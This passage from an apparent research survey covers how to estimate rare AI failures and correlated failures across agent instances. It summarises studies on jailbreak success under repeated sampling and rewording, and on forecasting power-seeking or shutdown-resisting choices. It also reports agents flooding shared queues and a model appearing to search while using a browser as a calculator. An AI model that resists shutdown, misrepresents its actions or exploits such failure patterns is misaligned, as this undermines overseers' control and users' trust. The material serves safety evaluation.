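Spam makes the concentration of comments in large threads hard to interpret. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia flagged 33,578 threads as spam because most comments were duplicates or a few accounts wrote nearly all of them. These threads are 0.8% of the total but hold about half of all stored comments. If this half and the 62% in large threads are shares of the same total, spam makes up roughly a fifth to four fifths of the comments in large threads. The filter may also remove some real conversations. If having few authors is enough to flag a thread, an exchange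 of eleven comments between two agents would count as spam.

Yee and Koh note that their data don't record which language model each agent uses. In the naming game, groups running on different models settled on different words, and Moltbook's totals would not show such differences.

A cluster would be most likely to matter in the largest threads, which are also the least studied. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia could guarantee complete records only for posts with fewer than 100 comments, so they excluded larger posts from their analyses of reply chains and timing. Their finding that threads are shallow therefore applies to posts that received about 38% of the comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 7,243 heavily discussed posts in greater depth and found one chain of 47 replies, though only about 0.5% of all threads with comments had chains of three or more.

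An experiment could measure influence directly by changing what some agents see. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a randomized experiment on a human platform where a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. Moltbook's operators could run the same test, or hide a post from a random half of the agents and compare what the two halves write next.

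## Separate instances and rare dangerous inputs

It is still unclear how much the agents on Moltbook influence one another. Most instances of commercial AI models, however, work only on their own user's task, and nothing they write reaches another instance. Failures can't spread between these instances, so the simplest average, the number of failures per use, predicts much more than it could in a population of interacting agents.

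### What rate times volume gets right

If a model fails once in 10,000 uses, a million uses should produce about 100 failures. The expected number is the sum of the failure probabilities of all the uses, so it doesn't depend on how unevenly the risk is spread among them or whether failures tend to coincide. The tendency to coincide only affects how far the count on a particular day may be from the expected number.

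If harm adds up in the same way, the average also gives the expected harm. That assumption is reasonable for wrong refunds, where a hundred mistakes cost about a hundred times as much as one, but less reasonable for a dangerous secret, because the first leak may do most of the damage.

The number of failures depends as much on the volume of use as on the failure rate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) converts a figure of 0.15% of weekly users into an approximate number of conversations, and allows for cases in which harm per use falls while total harm rises. If a developer halves the failure rate while use triples, the number of failures rises by half.

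The calculation needs a failure rate from representative inputs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated such rates in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to predict how often the new model would misbehave once released. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Across 60 combinations of model and misbehaviour, the predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates observed after release, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

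The simulation succeeded partly because many rates hardly changed between models. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same did about as well overall, but the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half. Its worst error was for cases where the model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated and real software, not to unrepresentative conversations.

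### Two systems with the same failure rate

Suppose two systems each fail once in 10,000 uses. In the "even" system, every input has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure. In the "concentrated" system, one input in 10,000 causes a failure every time and the rest never do.

If a tester draws inputs at random and runs each one once, the number of failures has exactly the same distribution in both systems, so no number of such tests can distinguish them. The tester can distinguish them by running a failed input again, because the even system will almost certainly succeed the second time and the concentrated system will fail again.

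The difference matters when users try the same input repeatedly. If p is an input's failure probability, the share of inputs that fail at least once in k attempts is

1 − average of (1 − p)^k.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) uses this formula for the share of problems that a model solves at least once. Applied to failures, it shows that the share of inputs that fail at least once in the even system rises from 0.01% after one attempt to 63% after 10,000, while in the concentrated system it stays at 0.01%. Both systems have the same total number of failures, but in the concentrated system they all come from the same few inputs.

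Someone who keeps resubmitting a forbidden request to the even system will eventually get an answer. In the concentrated system, resubmitting is useless for almost every request, but anyone who finds an input that works can rely on it and share it. The concentrated system is easier to repair, since blocking a few inputs removes all the failures.

Real models are somewhere in between. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several models 313 harmful requests and collected 10,000 answers to each. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

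| Model | Single answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The first column is based on the single answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, so it is not exactly an average failure rate. It is also a poor guide to the second column. Llama and Phi-4 have similar results after one answer, but after 10,000, Llama has given harmful answers to nearly three times as many requests as Phi-4.

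The second column depends on how many requests have very small failure probabilities. For one request, the chance of no failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The average over many requests can fall much more slowly, because the requests that have not yet failed are mostly those with the lowest failure probabilities. If the failure probability p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of requests without a failure after k attempts would be 1/(k + 1). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that a power law of this kind appears if and only if the distribution of p follows a power law near zero.

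Users also rarely repeat a request word for word. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewording. The chance measured for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of the chance for another.

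### Inputs too rare to appear in tests

In the concentrated system, a test finds a failure only if it includes one of the bad inputs. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which one prompt in 100 million makes a chat model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A million test prompts contain 0.01 such prompts on average, so there is a 99% chance that they contain none. Ten billion uses of the model would include about 100 such prompts.

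At the 95% confidence level, a million tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million, which still allows up to 30,000 failures in ten billion uses. Testing on representative inputs doesn't solve this problem. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of it appearing is about 10%.

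Comparing two models is just as hard. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, trained a model to avoid a security mistake when writing one line of code. Typically, neither the original nor the retrained model made the mistake in 2,000 runs each, so it took a few hundred thousand runs to tell whether the training had helped.

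One way to measure a rare failure on a known prompt with fewer samples is to sample from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives a bad answer 10% of the time, and the real model is a thousandth as likely to give each of those answers. The real model's failure rate is then about 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples with this approach. Reichherzer and colleagues combined it with extrapolation from the altered model, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. Both methods require the tester to already have the prompt, so they can't find a dangerous type of prompt that is missing from the tests.

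### Forecasting from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures on untested inputs. A test normally records only whether a query produced a failure, but they measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability p that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Queries with p = 1% and p = 0.0001% will both usually pass a single test, but the first is 10,000 times as likely to fail.

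The forecast uses the highest elicitation probabilities in the test set and asks how much higher they would get in a larger set. First, each probability is converted into a score:

score = −log(−log p).

The score rises with p, and any score converts back into a probability between 0 and 1, so a forecast can never exceed 100%. Next, the method plots how rare each of the ten highest scores is. In a test of 1,000 queries, about one query in 1,000 should reach the highest score, and about one in 100 should reach the tenth highest. If S is the share of queries that exceed a given score, the method fits the straight line

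log S = a × score + b

to those ten points. To forecast the worst of n queries, it sets S to 1/n and reads off the score.

Suppose the line passes through −2.0 at one query in 100 and −1.5 at one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in rarity then adds 0.5 to the score.

| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
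| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

Running each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably have produced no failures, but the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce a failure about one in five times it is run.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three standard patterns. In one, the Gumbel pattern, log S becomes a straight line for high scores. Jones and colleagues give a plausible reason to expect this pattern in language models, by analogy with how models improve during training, but they do not prove it.

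The same line gives three measures of risk, and two of them distinguish the even system from the concentrated one.

| Measure | Even system | Concentrated system |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate risk: chance of at least one failure in 10,000 uses | 63% | 63% |
| Worst-query risk: highest elicitation probability among 10,000 queries | 0.01% | 100% if a bad query is present (63% chance), otherwise 0% |
| Behaviour frequency: share of queries that fail more than half the time | 0% | 0.01% |

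### How accurate the forecasts were

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. Sampling enough answers to every query would have taken too much compute, so in most experiments p was the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate directly from the model.

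Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk in 86% of cases. Across all settings, the figure was 72%. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. The probabilities were mostly tiny, though, so even these errors were small in absolute terms.

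Jones and colleagues also made forecasts from the mean and standard deviation of all the scores, assuming a bell curve. These were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. The gap was larger for behaviour frequency, where the average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude with the line and 3.7 with the bell curve. The ten highest scores contained information about the worst cases that the mean and standard deviation lost.

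A smaller experiment, closer to real use, used 10,000 queries to measure how often Claude 3.5 Haiku's sampled answers contained a key piece of harmful information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would elicit that information more than half the time. In another experiment, 100,000 system prompts gave a model different jobs and personalities, and multiple-choice questions tested whether it would seek power or resist being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points when no prompt in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

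These forecasts all cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. Going from a million tests to ten billion uses is a ten-thousandfold increase, and nobody can check such a forecast before release. A line fitted to ten points also depends heavily on which queries are in the test.

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows that a small sample of extreme values can mislead. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model seemed to change the shape of the distribution of its most toxic answers. With 30,000 prompts, the apparent effect was 30 times smaller. Once Zhou corrected for the fact that toxicity scores cannot exceed 1, the extremes looked close to the Gumbel pattern. This mildly supports the straight line, although Zhou measured the toxicity of single answers, not elicitation probabilities.

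### When the tests lack a type of input

The line extends only the pattern in the test queries. Suppose, in the example with 1,000 test queries, one query in 20,000 is of a different type that always succeeds. The test has a 95% chance of containing none of these. The forecast for 100,000 queries is then still 19%, but about five of those queries will succeed every time.

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error of the forecast into parts:

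forecast score − actual highest score ≈ rank error + curvature error − missing-type error.

The rank error arises by chance, because the highest of 1,000 test scores is rarely the score that exactly one query in 1,000 would exceed. The standard way of fitting the line tends to make forecasts slightly too high. The curvature error appears when the true relationship is not a straight line, and it can make the forecast too high or too low. The missing-type error can only make the forecast too low.

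If a type makes up a share ε of all inputs, the chance that it is absent from m tests but present among N uses is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

For the prompt that occurs once in 100 million queries, this is 99%. A better line would not help, because the common queries may carry no information about the rare ones.

Checking that the test inputs resemble those in use isn't enough either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two collections of inputs can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still have very different worst cases. Their proof adds a high-risk type of input that makes up two in every N inputs. As N grows, the overall difference shrinks towards zero, but the gap between the worst cases does not.

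Forecasts were also too low in a test on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, they measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for every model at at least one deployment size. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models did not have consistently larger or smaller errors.

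This is a harsh test of the method because ten prompts out of 44 are almost a quarter of the sample, so the line describes fairly ordinary prompts as well as extreme ones. On a similar measure for one of the models, forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts but too high with 5,000 and 25,000. This may be because the scores level off near a maximum while the line keeps rising. The results show that the forecast can be badly wrong on real prompts, but not that missing types were the main cause.

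### Training a model to be easier to forecast

If the tests contain too little information about rare failures, one option is to change the model. Schwarzer and Niekum repeatedly split a set of training inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, fit the line to the test set, and measure how well it predicts the highest scores in the deployment set. They then adjust the model to reduce the prediction error.

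A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. In one experiment without a safeguard, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore uses a score to adjust the model only when doing so would lower the score.

The experiment used a small language model instructed never to reveal a password. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised against the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Forecast probabilities were typically off by a factor of almost 60 before training and about 2 afterwards. Training the model only to leak less cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

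The advantage was less clear in a second setting, where an agent had to reach a goal on a grid while avoiding traps. Training for forecastability cut the squared error by a factor of 14, while ordinary training for better performance cut it by a factor of 15. The new method did better only after a further statistical correction to both forecasts, with a factor of 52 compared with 26 for ordinary training.

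The first attempts on the toxic prompts failed because the models' replies collapsed, mostly into strings of asterisks, even though their forecasts improved. A later version, which limited how far training could change the model, cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts not used in training.

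These gains depend on having the rare inputs during training. Schwarzer and Niekum tested new prompts, but only of the types used in training. A developer who has never seen a type of attack cannot train the model to fail predictably on it. The method may be more useful when a developer collects a large set of inputs once and then needs many forecasts from small tests.

### When inputs are not independent

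Both the forecast and the training method treat inputs as independent draws, so one dangerous prompt does not make another more likely. Schwarzer and Niekum show that their training can still work when test and deployment inputs come from different sources, if samples of both are available. They still treat the draws from each source as independent.

This approximation is fair for users who don't know one another but less accurate for attackers, who copy prompts that work. In the concentrated system, one published prompt could raise the failure rate far above 1 in 10,000 without any change to the model.

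Contact between agents breaks the assumption more thoroughly, because one agent's output becomes another's input. Suppose 100 of ten billion uses contain a dangerous prompt, and each time the agent copies the prompt into a message that 50 other agents read. The number of dangerous inputs rises from 100 to 5,100 even if none of the recipients pass it on. If they do, the total depends on the reproduction number, which tests of separate instances don't measure. Such tests also leave out messages from other agents as a type of input. In experiments by Wu and colleagues, some models were much more likely to continue another agent's violation than to obey a direct request for one.

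## Instances that share a model or a resource

Instances that never exchange a message can still fail together. Suppose 10,000 copies of one model each do a different customer's bookkeeping, and the tax authority changes the layout of a form. If the model misreads the new layout, every copy that needs the form fails on the same day. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

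### The variance of a failure rate

Suppose each of N instances fails on a given day with probability p. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, each instance's result has variance σ² = p(1 − p). Let ρ be the correlation between the results of any two instances, so that their covariance is ρσ².

The variance of the total number of failures is the sum of N variances and N(N − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair. The failure rate is the total divided by N, so its variance is the variance of the total divided by N²:

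[Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²] / N² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

Adding instances shrinks the term (1 − ρ)/N but leaves ρ unchanged. With a failure rate of 1%, σ² is 0.0099, and the standard deviation of the daily rate, in percentage points, is as follows.

| Instances | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.001 | ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 3.1 |

If 10,000 instances fail independently, the rate on most days is between 0.8% and 1.2%. With a correlation of 0.1 the standard deviation is about 30 times larger, and a hundred times as many instances would barely reduce it. For estimating the failure rate, N correlated instances are worth

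N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

independent ones. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.1 even a million instances are worth only about 10. A correlation of 0.001 would be almost impossible to detect by comparing two instances, yet it more than triples the standard deviation for 10,000.

The standard deviation doesn't show how often bad days occur or how many instances fail on them. A correlation of about 0.1 and an average of 1% could mean that 11% of instances fail on one day in eleven and none fail on the other days, or that about 0.9% fail on ordinary days and every instance fails on one day in a thousand. In the first case, a year of records would include about 33 bad days. In the second, it would have a 69% chance of including no day of total failure, and the operator would then see a steady rate of 0.9% and conclude that the instances were independent.

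When every instance fails at once, a breakdown by instance shows no outlier. This differs from the local cluster in the hundred patches, where one patch behaved unlike the others and a breakdown by patch would have revealed it. The overall average changes and correctly describes the day of the failure, but the previous day's average showed no sign of the failure.

An operator can estimate the correlation from daily counts. If the daily rate across 10,000 instances has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.1, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.0024. Adding more instances could then reduce the standard deviation to no less than 0.49 percentage points.

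### When copies of one model fail together

Sharing a model does not by itself make failures coincide. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) studied rough numerical estimates by small models. After subtracting a model's average error on a question, the remaining errors of two runs on that question were practically independent. Across questions, however, two runs' errors had a correlation of about 0.91, because both tended to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction.

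Copies of a model therefore fail together to the extent that they receive the same inputs and that the input determines whether they fail. Let p(x) be the probability of failure on input x, with average p, and let s be the probability that two instances receive the same input. If their inputs are otherwise independent,

ρ = s × (variance of p(x)) / [p(1 − p)].

In the even system described earlier, where all inputs were equally risky, ρ is zero even if every instance receives the same input. In the concentrated system, where an input either always or never caused a failure, ρ equals s. Unrelated users rarely send the same request, so s is small and it is reasonable to treat their instances as independent. A news event, a changed form or a faulty document that many instances read can raise s for all of them.

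The wording of an input matters too. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) placed 17 agents on a simulated circle without instructing them to line up. At each step, every agent read a description of the others' relative positions and chose to move forward, stay or move back.

GPT-5.4 mini agents gathered in one place in all six runs at each of two step sizes when given six numbers summarizing the positions, but in none when given a histogram. Claude agents did the reverse at the larger step size, gathering in all six runs with either of two histograms and in none with the summary. The agents responded to one another's movements, so this is not pure coincidence. But the agents' choices also changed with the format when Ezaki and colleagues kept the positions fixed. A correlation measured for one model with one prompt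 may therefore be wrong for the same model with another prompt.

### Nine judges, two votes

An operator could try to avoid shared failures by using several different models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each question, and a model's answer counted as wrong if it differed from the most common human label.

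The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. The formula for the equivalent number of independent instances also applies to votes, and gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%). Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%, even after allowing for differences in question difficulty. Adding more judges would help little, because at this correlation any number of them is equivalent to at most 2.6 independent votes.

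Forecasting gives a similar result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face the same surprises, and their errors typically correlate at only 0.1 to 0.3.

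In the study of numerical estimates, the correlation between estimates was 0.91 when they came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. Thirty estimates from different models were therefore worth 1.65 independent ones, compared with 1.1 for thirty from the same model. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than models from different families.

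### The same choice at the same time

Similar choices can cause trouble even when each choice is reasonable. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents running on the same model all started building a game at once, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents were free to build anything impressive, and more than half built either a compiler or a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images). Although the agents could message one another, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

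Simultaneous demand from many instances can overwhelm a shared resource. Suppose 1,000 instances each use a server in half of all minutes, and the server can handle 600 at a time. Average demand is 500, whether or not the instances act independently. If they do, the standard deviation is about 16, so demand practically never reaches 600. If the correlation between any two instances is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 159, and demand exceeds 600 in about a quarter of all minutes, assuming it follows a bell curve.

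In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that asked for a place 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and only 117 accepted jobs, or about 20,000 requests per job. The agents' similarity may not fully explain this. When others are flooding a queue, it makes sense for any agent trying to get its own job done to ask more often, so very different agents might have flooded it too.

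*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes an experiment with two simulated servers that separates similarity from average behaviour more clearly. Nine agents each had one unfinished job and one last chance to submit it. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. A status report still listed A as unavailable, but the agents also saw a record that A had just completed a job. They could not message one another or see the others' choices.

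Sending seven jobs to A and two to B would have completed eight. Agents from four of the five models tested sent nearly every job to A, so A completed about six and B was idle. Agents from the fifth, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent too many jobs to B, the smaller server, and completed 4.9 on average. If each agent had independently chosen A with a probability of 74%, they would have completed 7.4 on average.

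Ezaki and colleagues then added a random number to each prompt without saying what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one. The two conditions used the same full set of prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped.

| Model | Numbers within a group | Share of requests to A | Average jobs completed | Groups completing all eight |
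|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Same | 74% | 5.12 | 0 of 24 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Different | 73% | 7.25 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Same | 66% | 5.50 | 1 of 24 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Different | 67% | 7.25 | 13 of 24 |

With shared numbers, Sol agents sent 74% of their requests to A, almost exactly the best rate for independent choices. But 17 groups sent every request to A and the other seven sent most of theirs to B, so no group divided its requests well. Comparing choices within each group reveals this problem, which the overall average hides.

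In tests with GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, crowding onto one server wasted no capacity when there were only six jobs or when the agents had a second round to finish. More information did not reliably prevent crowding. Haiku agents all still chose server A when they learned that nine jobs were competing. In an earlier test, groups of 16 Luna agents shared a report of recent traffic. In all 12 groups, every agent first chose server A, the ten that A rejected switched to server B, and the eight still waiting went back to A. The jobs finished sooner without the report.

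Anthropic expects more variety in real use because agents will have different backgrounds, and therefore different contexts, and because they presumably won't all run on Claude. The experiment with random numbers supports the point about contexts for Sol and Gemini, whose requests spread out when the prompts differed only in a meaningless way. Haiku still chose A every time. Different models make correlated errors, which is a reason to expect less variety from mixing them. Anthropic still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

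In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested groups of three or four agents that repeatedly decided whether to request a limited resource. Demand exceeded capacity in 53.8% of rounds with smaller models and 72.5% with larger ones. Random choices matched to capacity would have caused overloads in 26% to 31% of rounds in the two set-ups for which they give figures. They attribute the problem to agents reasoning similarly from a shared history, but agents would also cause more overloads if they simply made more requests. The comparison between small and large models was also not fully controlled, so this is weaker evidence about correlation than the experiment with two servers.

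### Correlation in a simulated market

In financial markets, a trader's mistake matters less if other traders' mistakes cancel it. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use the variance formula to describe when this cancellation fails. They split each trader's action into a response to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, and a remainder. The response pushes the price towards the true value. If the remainders have correlation ρ and variance σ², the variance of their average never falls below ρσ², which they call the aggregation floor.

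To estimate it, they gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios with different price gaps, recent trends, volatility and analysts' views. They removed the part of each model's actions that the price gap explained, then compared what was left. The variance of this remainder was 0.021 for a single model and the floor was 0.010, so even an unlimited number of such models would only roughly halve the variance.

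The correlation was higher between more capable models. A pair's average score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, together with whether the two models came from the same company, explained 58% of the variation in correlation. Coming from the same company made no statistically significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that buying models from several companies does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour.

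The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The 21 pairs come from seven models, each appearing in six pairs, so they are not 21 independent observations. The remainder also includes sensible reactions to trends and analysts' views. Two good models may react to these in the same way because that is the right reaction, in which case their correlation isn't a shared error. More capable models may also be more consistent, and less random variation would raise the measured correlation.

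Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in one asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language-model agents traded alongside traders that bought and sold at random. The price stayed closer to the true value when more of the traders were language models. Correlated behaviour therefore did not prevent accurate pricing when the agents had accurate information.

The result reversed when every agent received eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. In a market of only language-model agents, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Every agent saw the same instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the shared input created the coincidence. The experiment shows how damaging shared false information can be, but not that greater capability caused the damage. It also did not vary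 the number of agents. Ross and colleagues name doing so as an important remaining test of the floor.

### What predicts shared wrong answers

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to choose models that fail differently. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file compressor to measure how similar each pair of models' answers were. Texts that share structure take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. To remove similarity due only to length or common characters, they repeated the calculation with the characters shuffled and subtracted the similarity that this explained.

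They then checked how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs whose answers differed more in structure shared fewer wrong answers. The average rank correlation was −0.22 after accounting for the models' accuracy and the similarity in meaning of their answers. This is a modest effect, equivalent to about 5% of the remaining variation. With two stronger measures of meaning, the correlation was only −0.11 to −0.13.

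The measure had some practical value. Groups of five models selected for varied structure gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for groups of equally capable models. The gain may be small partly because there was little variety to select from, even though the models came from 20 providers.

The two studies are compatible. Ross and colleagues let capability vary and found that it predicted correlated trading, whereas Tieman and Markou held capability constant and looked for other predictors of shared wrong answers. Tieman and Markou's evidence, from 38 models, is firmer because they calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole models instead of treating every pair as independent. But they tested models on exam questions and left agents that use tools or work together to future research. Both studies suggest that the number of companies supplying the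 models is a poor measure of how independently the models fail.

### One agent per user

Sharing a resource is harder when each agent works for a different person. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a coordinator, a single agent serving all users, with a team in which each user had a separate agent. The team's agents could message one another. The four settings were:

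- researchers sharing a budget for running AI jobs overnight
- programmers trying to merge their code before a release deadline
- urgent patients seeking appointments at a fully booked clinic
- people arranging a group order or booking.

In the first two settings, the score is the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best achievable value. At the clinic, the score is the share of urgent patients booked in time without leaving the displaced patient unbooked.

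| Setting | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

For group orders and bookings, the coordinator's final order honoured one user's explicit request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the team's.

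The causes differed between settings. With the research budget, agents became less likely to act as teams grew. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. An agent that holds back may look prudent when tested alone, but if nearly all sixteen hold back, most of the work doesn't get done. In the code setting, teams rarely put the most valuable work first. For any two merged pieces of code, the more valuable one went first only 19–49% of the time, no better than a random order.

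Group orders often went wrong because of timing. The user's request was sent to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had it in view in only 47–67%. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs, while repeating the runs unchanged fixed 46%.

More communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams whose agents could not message one another scored 81%, compared with 70% for teams whose agents could, on the runs available for both. The agents without messaging could still read shared patient notes. With the research budget, which had no shared notes, teams without messaging achieved only 7% of the best result with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5.

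These results don't show how much of the gap comes from sharing a model, because Paliskara and colleagues did not compare these teams with teams of mixed models. The coordinator also had the advantage of receiving every user's request directly. But missing information wasn't the only problem. In 57% of the cases where an urgent patient's details arrived over several calls and an Opus 5 team failed to book the patient in time, the agent handling the case had all the relevant facts.

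Better instructions closed the gap in some settings. When clinic teams were told to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call, they reached 95% with Opus 5 and 92% with Sonnet 5, above their coordinators' original scores. In the code setting, Opus 5 agents that knew the release manager's order of priorities achieved about 97% of the best result, even without a leader. Every agent received the same list, which put each one at a different place in the queue.

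## Overall scores and component scores in deployed agent services

A company that offers an agent service usually runs a fixed set of tests on every new version and tracks the share that pass. This aggregate metric covers many parts of the software, so a serious fault in one part may hardly change it. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) measured how large this effect can be in an agent that their company, Lumivate, built to take food and drink orders.

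Zhang and colleagues divided the agent's software into layers, such as matching a customer's words to menu items or rejecting off-topic requests. Each layer has its own group of tests, called a slice. The tests check only the fixed rules around the language model and never call the model, so a given version of the software gets the same results every time. After all 238 tests passed, the researchers broke seven layers, one at a time.

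| Broken layer | Failed tests in its own slice | Failed tests elsewhere | Fall in slice score (points) | Fall in overall score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic filter | 4 of 11 | 0 | 36 | 1.7 |
| Detecting the customer's intent | 5 of 20 | 5 | 25 | 4.2 |
| Escalation rules | 8 of 16 | 3 | 50 | 4.6 |
| Security scan | 12 of 19 | 0 | 63 | 5.0 |
| Rewriting the customer's wording | 12 of 15 | 2 | 80 | 5.9 |
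| Splitting a request into steps | 10 of 11 | 4 | 91 | 5.9 |
| Matching words to menu items | 20 of 21 | 43 | 95 | 26.5 |

The last fault had a much larger effect on the overall score because many other layers depend on the menu items.

### Dilution

The overall score is an average in which each slice counts in proportion to its number of tests. Therefore

change in overall score = sum over slices of (slice's share of the tests) × (change in slice's score).

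For the off-topic filter, the fall in the overall score is 11/238 × 36.4, or 1.7 points. Even if all 11 of its tests had failed, the overall score would have fallen by only 4.6 points. If tests of other layers were added until the suite was ten times as large, the same fault would lower the overall score by only 0.17 points. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment for a coffee chain, using only 16 tests in total, the overall score fell by 6 to 38 points.

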